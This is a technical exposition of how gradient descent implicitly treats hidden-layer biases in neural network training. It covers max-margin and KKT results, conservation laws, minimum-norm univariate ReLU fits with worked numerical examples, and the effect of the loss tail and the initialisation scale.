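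The KKT conditions make the parallel explicit. In a two-layer network with neurons aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), let sᵢⱼ be 1 if neuron j is active on example i and 0 if it is inactive. When the neuron's input is exactly zero, sᵢⱼ can be anything in between. At a KKT point,

wⱼ = aⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = aⱼ Σ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

The formula for the bias is the formula for the weights with xᵢ replaced by 1. With a single training example at x = 2, a neuron that is active there ends up with a bias half the size of its weight. If the example were at x = 200, the bias would be 1/200 the size of the weight. The size of the bias depends on the units of the input, as it does for the intercept of a linear classifier.

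The biases also affect the output weights. By the chain rule, aⱼ² changes at the same rate as ‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ² under gradient flow, so the difference between them stays constant. The same rule, without the bias, kept a² − w² at 5 in the single-neuron example. At a KKT point the difference is zero, so |aⱼ| equals the norm of the vector (wⱼ, bⱼ).

Ji and Telgarsky list biases among the components that homogeneity rules out, but one of their experiments has them in the first layer. They labelled points in the plane with a random network that included a bias, then appended a 1 to every input before training another network on those labels. This gave the trained network first-layer biases while keeping it homogeneous. They report that appending the 1 made the max-margin network much simpler. If later layers have biases, the proof above fails at its first use of Euler's identity.

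A bias can become a negligible part of the norm if it enters the output with a different power from the weights. Nacson and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier whose intercept is b² instead of b. An intercept of 100 then adds only 100 to the squared norm, while a weight of 100 adds 10,000. As the required margin grows, the intercept's share becomes negligible, and the classifier with the lowest loss at each norm approaches an SVM with an unpenalised, though non-negative, intercept. A first-layer bias is therefore treated like a weight because it scales in the same way.

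### A KKT point that is not even a local optimum

The theorem would be stronger if gradient flow always found the lowest loss possible at each parameter norm. Nacson and colleagues show that the parameters with the lowest loss at a given norm have a margin within log n of the largest possible at that norm. After dividing by ‖θ‖^L, this gap vanishes as the norm grows, so these parameters approach the global solution of the max-margin problem. If gradient flow converges to a smaller normalised margin, other parameters of the same norm have a lower loss.

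Training can end with a margin well below the largest possible. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) gives an example with two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases, and two training examples, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1. Suppose that at the start one neuron is active on both examples and has a positive output weight, while the other is inactive on both. The inactive neuron has zero gradient, so its weights never change, and the active neuron has to fit both examples by itself. The examples' first coordinates have opposite signs and cancel, so the neuron can only use the small second coordinate to fit them both.

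When gradient flow's limit is scaled to a margin of 1, the active neuron has input weights (0, 2) and output weight 2. Its output on either example is 2 · (2 · ¼) = 1, and the squared norm is 8. Two neurons, each pointing towards its own example and inactive on the other, achieve the same margin with a total squared norm of only 3.88. Gradient flow therefore ends with less than half the best possible normalised margin.

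Solutions with a smaller norm also exist near the limit. Changing the active neuron's input weights from (0, 2) to (0.025, 1.9) leaves its output on (1, ¼) at 1 but lowers its output on (−1, ¼) to 0.9. A small second neuron pointing towards (−1, ¼) can supply the missing 0.1 and adds only 0.19 to the squared norm, so the total squared norm falls from 8 to 7.80. Smaller versions of the same change also reduce the norm, so the limit is not a local optimum. It still meets the KKT conditions because they involve only first derivatives, and a neuron whose parameters are all zero has no first-order effect on the output.

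Vardi and colleagues note that the shortfall has no upper limit. If the second coordinate is 0.01 instead of ¼, the squared norm at gradient flow's limit is 50 times the smallest possible. They also point out that standard random initialisation produces the required start with constant probability. For this pair of examples, that probability is about 0.6% if the neurons' initial directions are uniformly random, counting either neuron as the active one.

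Their example has no biases, and adding first-layer biases can fix the problem it shows. Appending a 1 to each input gives the two examples a large shared component, so a single neuron can fit both with a small norm. The squared norms below are for training that again starts with one neuron active on both examples and the other inactive on both.

| Network and inputs | At gradient flow's limit | Smallest possible |
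|---|---|---|
| No biases | 8 | 3.88 |
| First-layer biases | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| No biases, inputs × 10 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| First-layer biases, inputs × 10 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

At the original input scale, the biases turn a poor KKT point into the global optimum. When the inputs are ten times larger, the 1 appended to them is comparatively small, so the biases barely help.

Vardi and colleagues prove stronger guarantees for other architectures. In fully connected linear networks of any depth, gradient flow reaches a global optimum once the loss is below the threshold. For two-layer ReLU networks without shared weights, the limit is a local optimum if no hidden neuron has an input of exactly zero on any training example. This result also covers networks with first-layer biases, since such a bias is a weight on a constant input. Requiring only that every neuron have non-zero weights is not enough, because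 they construct a network with four hidden neurons that meets this condition but converges to a KKT point that is not a local optimum. In networks with three or more layers and sparse connections, the limit may not be a local optimum even when every neuron's input is non-zero.

### Very wide two-layer networks

The trap in the two-neuron example depends on having no neuron in a useful position. A randomly initialised neuron has about a 21% chance of being in one, meaning it is active only on (−1, ¼) and has a positive output weight. With 20 neurons, the chance that none is in such a position is below 1%.

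Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, extend this idea to the limit of infinitely many neurons and obtain the global max-margin solution. Each neuron's contribution must be homogeneous of order 2 in its own parameters and differentiable with Lipschitz gradients. For every possible neuron there must be another with the opposite output, and together the possible neurons must be able to fit any labels on the training inputs. The initial neurons must cover every direction in parameter space. The theorem also assumes that the distribution of neurons over directions and the relative weights of the examples in the gradient both converge during training.

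Coverage of every direction matters because, by Euler's identity, the length of a neuron of order 2 grows at a rate, relative to its current length, that depends only on its direction. This rate is proportional to how much a neuron of length 1 in that direction would raise the margins, averaged using the examples' weights in the gradient. In the two-neuron example, a small neuron pointing towards (−1, ¼) would grow about twice as fast, relative to its length, as the neuron that fits both examples, and would eventually overtake it. When some neurons start near every direction, the fastest-growing directions come to dominate. Having all the neurons in those directions is also the condition for a global optimum, because the max-margin problem becomes convex with infinitely many neurons.

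The conditions are demanding. The differentiability requirement excludes ordinary ReLUs but allows squared ReLUs. Chizat and Bach have a separate theorem for ReLUs that uses a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, but it needs an additional convergence assumption that they describe as arguably too strong. They left open whether this convergence occurs, and their result doesn't give the number of neurons or amount of training needed for a given accuracy.

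Ji and Telgarsky give a version for finitely many squared-ReLU neurons. If at some moment every direction has a neuron within ε of it, and each neuron is already within ε of its own final direction, the limiting normalised margin is at most 4ε below the infinite-width optimum. The number of neurons needed to cover every direction grows exponentially with the input dimension, so the condition is realistic only in low dimensions.

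Chizat and Bach write each ReLU neuron as acting on (x, 1), so the norm includes the hidden biases too. If training updates only the output layer, the hidden weights and biases keep their random initial values, and the norm that gradient descent keeps small contains only the output weights. The result is an SVM with a fixed set of random features. In simulations with 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and 15-dimensional inputs whose class depended on only two coordinates, training both layers gave a lower test error than training the output layer alone.

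## What counting the biases does to the learned function

For a two-layer ReLU network with a single input, the effect of counting the first-layer biases in the norm on the learned function can be worked out exactly. A kink of a given size adds more to the norm the farther it is from x = 0. This preference for kinks near zero selects one function, whereas counting only the weights often leaves infinitely many tied for the smallest norm. The strength of the preference depends on where zero lies relative to the data.

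### A quantity that gradient flow conserves

As the previous section noted, gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² − b² constant for each hidden neuron. To see why, take one neuron, aσ(w·x + b), in a network with any number of others. Dividing a by a positive number k and multiplying both w and b by k leaves the neuron's output as it was. The loss is therefore constant along this family of parameters, so its gradient has no component in the direction of the family. At k = 1 that direction is (−a, w, b), which gives

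a ∂𝓛/∂a = w · ∂𝓛/∂w + b ∂𝓛/∂b.

Substituting the rates of change under gradient flow and multiplying by 2 gives

d/dt (a² − ‖w‖² − b²) = 0.

The bias appears beside the weights because both must be rescaled together to preserve the output. The argument does not depend on the form of the loss, so the law holds for both squared and logistic loss.

Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved the law for every hidden neuron of a deep network, with the squared norm of all the neuron's outgoing weights in place of a². They left out the biases for simplicity and remarked that the result extends to them. Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, stated the version with biases for a single input. Jentzen and Riekert (2021), in *Convergence analysis for gradient flows in the training of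 artificial neural networks*, proved it for any number of inputs in a network that also has an output bias. The output bias belongs to no hidden neuron, so it doesn't enter the law.

The output weight is balanced against the input weight and bias together, not against the input weight alone. Suppose a neuron starts with output weight a = 1, input weight w = 1 and bias b = 0, and the only training example is x = 1 with label +1. Because x = 1, w and b have equal derivatives and grow by equal amounts. When b reaches 1, w is 2 and a² is 5, so a² − w² − b² is still 0, but a² − w² has risen from 0 to 1.

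With finite steps, the law holds only approximately. The terms proportional to the step size η cancel as before, but each step still changes a² − ‖w‖² − b² by η² times the same combination of squared derivatives. For the related problem of matrix factorisation, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance between the two factors stays small if the step size shrinks slightly faster than 1/√t.

### The cost of one kink

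Now let the input be a single number. The neuron aσ(wx + b) has its kink at t = −b/w, where the slope changes by s = a|w|. Rescaling the neuron changes neither t nor s, but it does change the norm. The representational cost is half the sum of squares at the cheapest setting. Since b = −wt,

½(a² + w² + b²) = ½(a² + w²(1 + t²)) ≥ |a||w|√(1 + t²) = |s|√(1 + t²).

The inequality holds because half the sum of the squares of two numbers is never less than the product of the numbers. The two sides are equal when a² = w² + b². If the norm leaves out the bias, the same step gives ½(a² + w²) ≥ |s|, with equality when a² = w². This bound does not depend on the position of the kink.

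For a slope change of 1 at t = 0, the minimum penalty is 1 under either norm. At t = 3 it is still 1 if the bias is not counted, with a = w = 1 and b = −3. If the bias is counted, the minimum is √10, or about 3.16, at a = 1.78, w = 0.56 and b = −1.69. The output weight a is larger and w is smaller in this case because increasing w would also increase the magnitude of b.

For a fixed function, a neuron's norm including the bias is smallest when a² = w² + b², which is the conservation law with a constant of zero. If all the parameters start near zero, so does a² − w² − b², and gradient flow keeps it there. Once a neuron has grown, it is therefore close to its smallest-norm setting if the norm includes the bias, but generally not if the norm leaves the bias out. This is the most direct sense in which gradient flow counts hidden biases. However, the same is true of every run from a small start,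 whichever function it reaches, so the law alone isn't enough to establish that training finds the function with the smallest total norm.

### From neurons to functions

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, calculated the cost of a whole function f when the network can have any number of neurons and the norm excludes the biases. It is

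max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute slope changes at the kinks. The second expression is needed because the neurons also have to produce any overall slope. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but a network has to build it from neurons as σ(x) − σ(−x), which gives a penalty of 2.

Many papers add an affine term, a₀x + b₀, and leave both of its parameters out of the norm. The penalty is then ∫|f″(x)| dx. Here a₀x is a skip connection, a direct path from input to output, and b₀ is an output bias. The affine term also makes the direction a neuron faces irrelevant, since σ(x − t) and σ(t − x) differ only by x − t, which the affine term can supply.

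Savarese and colleagues warn that penalising the hidden biases would substantially change their results, and Boursier and Flammarion worked out how. With a free affine term, the cost becomes

∫√(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx,

which is the cost of one kink added up over all of them. Some functions become impossible to represent at a finite norm. If f″(x) = 1/(1 + x²), for example, the total slope change is π, but the weighted integral is infinite because the function goes on bending too much at large x. Without the free affine term, the formula gains a further term for the affine part of f.

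### Four data points

The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) show how the two costs rank different fits. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a function with slopes 0, 1 and 2. It has kinks at x = 1 and x = 2, each with a slope change of 1. Extending the first line to the right and the last line to the left until they meet at x = 1.5 gives another function that passes through all four points. It has one kink, with a slope change of 2.

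With free biases, both functions have a penalty of 2. When the biases count, the penalty is lower for the single kink, at 2√(1 + 1.5²) = 3.606, than for the pair, at √2 + √5 = 3.650. The two functions make different predictions between the middle two points. At x = 1.5, the single kink gives 0 and the pair gives 0.5.

A smooth function can also pass through all the points. One example is 0 up to x = 1, (x − 1)² from 1 to 2, and 2x − 3 from there on. Its slope rises steadily from 0 to 2, so its norm is also 2 when the biases are free. When the biases are counted, its norm is 3.620, between those of the other two fits. Representing it exactly would take infinitely many neurons, but the norm doesn't penalise the number of neurons.

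The single kink has a smaller penalty because of the triangle inequality. A kink at t with slope change s can be represented by the vector (s, st), whose length, |s|√(1 + t²), is the kink's penalty. Adding the vectors of two kinks that bend the same way merges them into one. The new kink is at the weighted average of the old positions, and the function changes only between them. Here (1, 1) + (1, 2) = (2, 3), which has length √13 = 3.606, while the separate lengths add up to √2 + √5 = 3.650. Merging reduces the penalty unless the kinks were already in the same place. With free biases the penalty is only |s|, so merging does not reduce it.

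Integrating by parts twice shows that, for two convex fits that agree outside some interval, the difference in cost is the area between their graphs, with the area at x weighted by (1 + x²)^(−3/2). The lower graph has the lower cost. The weight is 1 at x = 0, 0.35 at x = 1 and 0.09 at x = 2, and for large x it falls like 1/x³. The preference for the lower graph is therefore strong near zero and very weak far from it, as the table shows for the same four points moved along the x-axis.

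| Inputs | Cost of one kink | Cost of two kinks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred (shifted by −1.5) | 2.000 | 2.236 | 0.236 |
| As given | 3.606 | 3.650 | 0.045 |
| Shifted by 10 | 23.0868 | 23.0870 | 0.0002 |

If the biases were not counted, every entry in the cost columns would be 2. Shifting the inputs by 10 does not change the shape of the problem, but it reduces the preference for a single kink to less than one part in 100,000. Changing the units can have a similar effect. Multiplying or dividing all the inputs by 100 reduces the relative difference from 1.2% at the original positions to below 0.002%.

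### Free biases leave many solutions

The tie in the four-point example is typical. *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data* (Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues, 2020) describes, for a given dataset, every function that fits it with the smallest total slope change. Finding such a function is also the minimum-norm problem for a network with free biases and a free affine term.

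Connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines always gives a solution. It is the only one if no two neighbouring interior points bend the graph the same way, as when the data zigzag. Otherwise there are uncountably many solutions. In the four-point example, every solution is 0 up to x = 1 and 2x − 3 from x = 2. Between those inputs it can follow any curve that keeps the whole graph convex. These curves all lie in the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1.5, 0) and (2, 1).

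Some of these solutions have few kinks, but their norm is no smaller than that of the others. Debarre and colleagues show that the fewest possible kinks for a run of k neighbouring points that all bend the graph the same way is k/2, rounded up. The four-point example has k = 2, so it needs one kink. If k is odd and at least 3, infinitely many solutions have the fewest kinks, because one kink can slide along while the others shift to match.

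Trained networks can learn different functions from the set. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with two networks, one with 20 hidden neurons and one with 100, using a penalty of 10⁻⁵ on the weights only. Both reached the smallest possible cost, 4.35, but they learned visibly different functions. One could turn gradually where the other turned abruptly, with no difference in cost.

### Counting the biases leaves one solution

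Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the norm includes the biases but not the affine term, exactly one function fits the data with the smallest parameter norm. Merging the kinks within each gap between neighbouring inputs shows that this function needs at most one kink per gap, and so at most n − 1 for n examples.

Their proof then treats the slopes at the data points as the unknowns. Suppose the function enters the gap from x to x′ with slope s and leaves it with slope s′, and let δ be the slope of the straight line between the two data points. Because the function must pass through both points, s and s′ determine where the kink is. Its cost is

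√( (s′ − s)² + (x′(s′ − δ) − x(s − δ))² ).

In the four-point example, the middle gap has s = 0, s′ = 2 and δ = 1, and the formula again gives √(4 + 9) = √13. The penalty for a whole fit is a sum of such terms, each involving only neighbouring slopes, so dynamic programming can minimise it one gap at a time. Boursier and Flammarion use the same structure to prove that the minimum is unique.

The unique solution often has the fewest kinks of any function that fits the data. This holds whenever the join-the-dots graph never bends the same way at four or more data points in a row, which means that no six consecutive points are in convex or concave position. Boursier and Flammarion note that data from a piecewise linear function can meet this condition, while data from a quadratic may not.

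Six points are enough for the result to fail. The paper plots one example, and another can be checked by hand. Take inputs −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5 with targets 6, 2, 0, 0, 2 and 6. The fit with the fewest kinks has two, at −2 and 2, each with a slope change of 2. It is flat between them, and its penalty is 4√5 ≈ 8.94. The minimum-norm solution has three kinks, with a slope change of 2 at 0 and of 1 at −3 and 3, and its penalty is 2 + 2√10 ≈ 8.32.

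The three-kink function has a smaller weighted area under it than the two-kink function, despite its extra kink. It lies below the two-kink function between −1 and 1, where the area between them is 1. It lies above between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3, where the areas add up to 2. If all areas had the same weight, the two-kink function would have the smaller total. But the weight at zero is more than ten times as large as it is at −2 or 2, so the area between −1 and 1 outweighs the other two combined.

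Adding 10 to every input reverses the result. The two-kink function then has norm 40.2077, and the three-kink function has norm 40.2092. Boursier and Flammarion's exact test for six points confirms that two kinks are now optimal. Moving the origin has therefore changed which function has the smallest norm, although the shape of the data is the same.

Longer convex stretches make the mismatch worse. On random data with 35 points in convex position, Boursier and Flammarion found that the minimum-norm solution rarely had the fewest kinks. It appeared that it could have close to 34, when 17 would have been enough. Counting the biases thus favours few kinks without minimising their number. A different penalty can minimise the number directly. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, use one that raises the sizes of the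 parameters to a power below 1, which penalises one large slope change less than several small ones.

A function with fewer kinks does not necessarily predict better on new data. Boursier and Flammarion call the benefit unclear, because the usual generalisation guarantees depend on the norm of the parameters rather than the number of neurons.

### Classification

In classification, the network only has to reach a margin of at least 1 on every example, rather than fit exact targets. This freedom removes the problem with convex stretches. Boursier and Flammarion show that with a single input and a free affine term, every minimum-norm classifier that counts the biases has the fewest kinks possible, whatever the data. They believed that the minimum-norm classifier was also unique but did not prove it.

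Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, proved uniqueness and described the solutions exactly. Sorted by input, the examples form runs with the same label. The theorem requires at least three label changes, with the first two runs at negative inputs and the last two at positive ones. Under either norm, the best classifier has a margin of exactly 1 at the two inputs either side of each label change. All its kinks lie in the runs between the first and the last, and they bend the graph down in positive runs and up in negative ones.

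With free biases, every function of this kind is optimal, and there are generally infinitely many. When the biases are counted, only the function with a single kink in each of those runs is optimal. If the label changes r times, that function has r − 1 kinks and r straight pieces. Drabik and colleagues also proved that including or omitting the free affine term does not change which functions are optimal.

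The loss can rule out some solutions even when the norm does not count the biases. For logistic loss with a small enough penalty on the weights alone, Drabik and colleagues show that all the kinks in one run must lie between the same two neighbouring inputs. If a training input lay between two kinks, the network could raise the margin at that input without increasing the norm. Most of the classifiers that minimise the norm without counting biases are therefore not limits of the solutions such training would reach as the penalty shrinks to zero.

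These results concern global minima, but gradient flow on the logistic loss is only guaranteed to approach a KKT point. Drabik and colleagues give an example with inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 and labels +1, −1, +1 and −1. With free biases and no affine term, the lowest cost is 6, but some networks with four hidden neurons are at KKT points with costs of 7 and 11. They construct a similar example in which the cost includes the biases. For KKT points in that setting, the best general bound they cite is 32r + 67 straight pieces, where r is the number of label changes. With three label changes, the bound allows up to 163 pieces, compared with 3 at the global minimum.

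Adding the free affine term makes every KKT point a global minimum. It also breaks homogeneity, so the theorem that gradient flow approaches a KKT point no longer applies. Which solution gradient flow selects in the homogeneous network remains open, and Drabik and colleagues caution that this would be hard to test experimentally because the parameters' direction can converge extremely slowly.

### An experiment with and without the biases in the penalty

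Boursier and Flammarion tested the regression theory by training networks with 200 hidden neurons on a small one-dimensional dataset. They penalised the squared norm of the parameters with a coefficient of 0.001, either including the biases in the penalty or leaving them out. They drew all the initial parameters from a Gaussian with variance 1/√200 (a standard deviation of about 0.27). The networks had no free affine term.

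When the penalty included the biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. Many neurons were active, but their kinks had gathered in the same two places. When the penalty left out the biases, the kinks were scattered, and the function curved almost smoothly near x = −0.5 and had a clear kink at x = 0. Adding a free affine term gave much the same contrast, except that the clear kink at x = 0 disappeared and the function was even smoother between −0.5 and 0. Larger initial parameters gave similar results.

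In a footnote, Boursier and Flammarion report that when the initial parameters are small, both penalties give functions with few kinks. They attribute this to implicit regularisation of the biases, which they say is significant in that case.

The conservation law makes their explanation plausible. Suppose the penalty is ½λ times the sum of squares. If it includes the biases, a² − w² − b² shrinks at the relative rate 2λ, so the penalty and the loss favour the same balance. If it leaves the biases out, the penalty pulls the neuron towards a² = w² instead. For λ = 0.001, either pull acts over roughly 1/(2λ) = 500 units of training time, where one unit is 1/η steps. A network can fit the data long before that. If its fit already has few kinks and the lowest total slope change, a penalty on the weights alone does not push it towards a different fit, because no other fit has a lower penalty.

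This is an interpretation, though, and the experiment was not designed to test it. Boursier and Flammarion say they aimed only to illustrate the minimisers of the two penalised problems, without regard to how training finds them. The main comparison shows the effect of an explicit penalty. The evidence about implicit regularisation comes from the footnote, which gives no figures.

### Whether training favours the norm with the biases

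Boursier and Flammarion argue that the norm with the biases describes training better, even when the explicit penalty leaves them out, because weights and biases follow the same update rule. In their view, this is why penalties with and without the biases often give similar results in practice.

The premise is correct for plain gradient descent. The conservation law also supports the conclusion, since it balances the output weight against w² + b², not w² alone. Lyu and Li's theorem for logistic loss supports it too, since its max-margin problem counts first-layer biases in full.

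Using the same update rule for weights and biases does not show that training minimises the norm. Boursier and Flammarion acknowledge that, with squared loss, gradient flow sometimes reaches a fit that doesn't have the smallest norm. For classification, training is only guaranteed to converge in direction to a KKT point, which may not have the smallest norm. The shared update rule is therefore a better reason to choose one norm over the other than to expect training to minimise either.

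The argument for counting hidden biases in the norm also applies to the affine term's slope and the output bias, because gradient descent updates all parameters by the same rule. The regression theory leaves these two out of the norm because this simplifies the mathematics. For classification, Drabik and colleagues have shown that the optimal functions are the same with an unpenalised affine term as with no affine term. For regression, the evidence that leaving the two parameters out is harmless comes from experiments.

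Results may also be similar in practice because the norm with the biases can be nearly the same for different fits. In the four-point example, it can be lower for one fit than for another by 1% or by less than 0.001%, depending on the position and scale of the inputs. When the difference is that small, training for a realistic time may not separate the two fits, and the starting point could matter more than whether the norm includes the biases.

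### More than one input

The exact results above are for a single input. With several inputs, the same inequality gives the penalty on one neuron as |a|√(‖w‖² + b²), which equals |a|‖w‖√(1 + r²), where r is the distance from the origin to the boundary at which the neuron switches on. As with a single input, counting the biases makes the penalty larger for boundaries farther from the origin.

*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Willett and colleagues, 2019) extends the formula for free biases to several inputs. The extended formula replaces the second derivative with the Radon transform, which records a function's integrals over all flat slices of the input space. Boursier and Flammarion consider it very challenging to characterise the minimum-norm functions that fit a dataset when there are several inputs.

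Part of the one-input analysis carries over to several inputs. Two neurons that are active on the same examples and have output weights of the same sign can still be merged by adding their vectors. Boursier and Flammarion cite a theorem for several inputs, without a free affine term, which states that a minimum-norm fit to n examples needs at most n + 1 neurons. But the proof of uniqueness works through the data points and gaps in sequence, and they have a natural order only when there is one input. With two or more inputs, the boundaries are lines or planes that cross one another.

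## How the loss and the starting point change the result

The max-margin results in the earlier sections apply to losses with an exponential tail, meaning that the loss on an example shrinks like e^(−q) as its q grows. A loss that shrinks more slowly can lead to a different classifier. With squared loss, the result also depends on where training starts. In all these cases, plain gradient descent updates weights and biases by the same rule, but the share of the fit that comes from the biases can range from none to all.

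### Exponential and polynomial tails

Under the exponential loss, the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate the gradient, as described in the section on linear classifiers. This does not happen under the loss 1/q, whose derivative has size 1/q². An example with q = g has only 1.5² = 2.25 times the influence of one with q = 1.5g, however large g becomes, so every example helps determine the final direction, including those far from the boundary.

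For a linear classifier whose weight vector has length r and direction u, the total loss is 1/r times Σ 1/(u·zᵢ), where zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ as before. The best direction at every length is therefore the one that minimises Σ 1/(u·zᵢ).

Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* that if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one. The regularisation path consists of the weight vectors with the lowest loss at each length. The theorem covers any convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, provided that the data are separable and the steps are small. The proof uses the fact that a small gradient step never moves the weights farther from a point whose loss is still lower than theirs.

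If the loss has an exponential tail, as the logistic and cross-entropy losses do, the regularisation path leads to the max-margin direction. A loss with a polynomial tail also gives a definite direction, but it can differ from the max-margin direction.

The earlier two-point example had inputs x = 4 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. Its boundary tends to x = 1 under the exponential loss, to 0.48 under a loss with tail 1/q, and to 0.62 under one with tail 1/q². The norm that defines the regularisation path is √(w² + b²) in all three cases, so the intercept counts equally in each. The boundary differs because, under the 1/q and 1/q² tails, the example at x = 4 never loses its influence and keeps pushing the intercept up.

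Large classes increase the difference. Suppose the training set has 100 copies of z = (0.6, 0.8) and one of z = (0.6, −0.8). The largest margin for a weight vector of length 1 is 0.6, in the direction (1, 0), however many copies there are. Gradient descent on a loss with tail 1/q ends with a margin of only 0.14, or 0.018 if there are 10,000 copies. Ji and colleagues prove that for a loss with tail q^(−p), the final margin can shrink like n^(−1/(p+1)) as the number of examples n grows, even though the largest possible margin stays the same.

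Some losses give no final direction. Ji and colleagues construct a loss that switches between e^(−q) and 1/q infinitely often, with the switches spaced so that the direction of the regularisation path oscillates forever. They also caution that poor margins don't fully explain why practitioners avoid losses with polynomial tails.

### Squared loss and the nearest solution

Squared loss can reach zero at finite parameter values, so training stops there and the result still depends on the starting point. In linear regression, training reaches the exact fit nearest to its starting point. This result appeared without proof in the first section, and its proof takes three steps.

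Let the model be θ·x, with a constant input of 1 included in x so that θ contains the bias. The gradient of the squared loss is a sum of the inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by the error on that example. Every step therefore moves θ by a linear combination of the inputs, so if training starts at θ₀ and converges to θ*, then θ* − θ₀ is also a linear combination of them.

Let v be any other exact fit. Both v and θ* give the correct output on every example, so (v − θ*)·xᵢ = 0 for every i. The vector v − θ* is therefore at right angles to every input, and hence to θ* − θ₀.

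By Pythagoras's theorem,

‖v − θ₀‖² = ‖v − θ*‖² + ‖θ* − θ₀‖²,

so v is farther from the start than θ* is.

If gradient descent fits wx + b to a single example with input x = 2 and target 3, starting from w = b = 0, the solution (w, b) must be a multiple of (2, 1). The only multiple that satisfies 2w + b = 3 is w = 1.2, b = 0.6. The weight contributes 2.4 of the output and the bias contributes 0.6, or a fifth. In general, when one example is fitted from zero, the bias contributes 1/(1 + ‖x‖²) of the output, which is 96% at x = 0.2 and 0.25% at x = 20.

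If the bias starts at 2 instead of 0, training has only an error of 1 to correct and ends at w = 0.4, b = 2.2. The two solutions agree at x = 2, but at x = 0 the one that started with a bias of 0 predicts 0.6 and the one that started with a bias of 2 predicts 2.2. Under the logistic loss, the starting value of the bias would eventually become negligible.

The bias's share can be much larger when there are many examples, because every example contributes to the same bias. Suppose n inputs are orthogonal, each has squared length d, and all have the same target. Each input then has the same coefficient c in the solution. The weights contribute cd to the output on each example and the bias contributes cn, so the bias supplies n/(n + d) of the fit. With d = 100, its share is about 1% for one example and a third for 50.

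This choice between weights and bias exists only when more than one combination of them fits the data. Two distinct points on a line determine both w and b, whatever the starting point.

### Lazy and rich training

In a homogeneous network of order L, larger starting parameters need to move less, relative to their size, to change the output by a given amount. Suppose we multiply all the starting parameters by a large number α and the network still outputs zero at the start, for instance because each neuron is paired with one that has the opposite output. The gradient of the output is then about α^(L−1) times as large, so the parameters need to move only about 1/α^(L−1) to change the output by 1. Relative to their starting length, that is a movement of about 1/α^L, or one part in 10,000 for a two-layer network with α = 100.

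In this lazy regime, the parameters barely move, so the gradient of the output barely changes and the network acts like a linear model with that gradient as its input. The argument for linear regression therefore applies. In the rich regime, which results from starting with small parameters, the parameters move far relative to their starting length and the gradient changes during training.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition for a diagonal linear network,

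f(x) = Σ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ.

This is a linear model with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but gradient flow acts on uᵢ and vᵢ. Both start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. The derivative of the output with respect to uᵢ is 2uᵢxᵢ, so uᵢ changes at a rate proportional to its own size, and vᵢ changes at the opposite relative rate. As one grows exponentially the other shrinks, which gives

βᵢ = 2α² sinh(hᵢ).

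Here hᵢ is the i-th coordinate of a combination of the training inputs, with coefficients that depend on the errors made during training.

If α is large, hᵢ stays small and sinh(hᵢ) is close to hᵢ. The coefficients are then a combination of the inputs, as in ordinary linear regression, and training reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squares, Σβᵢ². If α is small, hᵢ must become large, and sinh grows exponentially. At α = 0.01, raising hᵢ from 5 to 10 raises βᵢ from 0.015 to 2.2. A coefficient with a slightly larger hᵢ therefore accounts for nearly all of the fit, and in the limit training minimises the sum of absolute values, Σ|βᵢ|, which favours solutions with many zeros.

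Between the two limits, Woodworth and colleagues show that training minimises α² Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where

q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

This function is close to z²/4 near zero and grows like |z| log|z| for large z.

Treating the intercept as a coefficient with a constant input of 1 shows how the transition affects a bias. For a single example with x = 2 and target 3, the solution depends on α as follows.

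| Starting scale α | w | b |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy limit | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.494 | 0.012 |
| Rich limit | 1.5 | 0 |

In the rich limit, the bias vanishes because the input, 2, is larger than the constant, 1. If the input is x = 0.5 instead, the constant is larger and the bias supplies the entire fit, with b = 3 and w = 0. In the lazy limit, the bias supplies 80% of the fit at x = 0.5. The units of the input matter in both regimes, but in the rich limit a small change of units can take the bias's contribution from zero to the entire fit.

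The relative starting sizes of the parameters matter too, though only outside the rich limit. If the bias's u and v start at 2α while the weight's start at α, training in the lazy limit minimises w² + b²/4 instead of w² + b², which raises b from 0.6 to 1.5 in the example with x = 2. The rich limit is still w = 1.5, b = 0. Woodworth and colleagues found the same pattern in ReLU networks with one input, biases in both layers and 10,000 hidden neurons. Networks with a small start joined the data points with straight lines, whatever the relative scale of the layers, while those with a large start learned smooth curves that depended on the relative scale.

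The straight lines are not enough to determine which norm training favours. Joining neighbouring points always gives the smallest norm if the norm excludes the biases, but in the four-point example of the previous section, another fit had a smaller norm when the biases were included.

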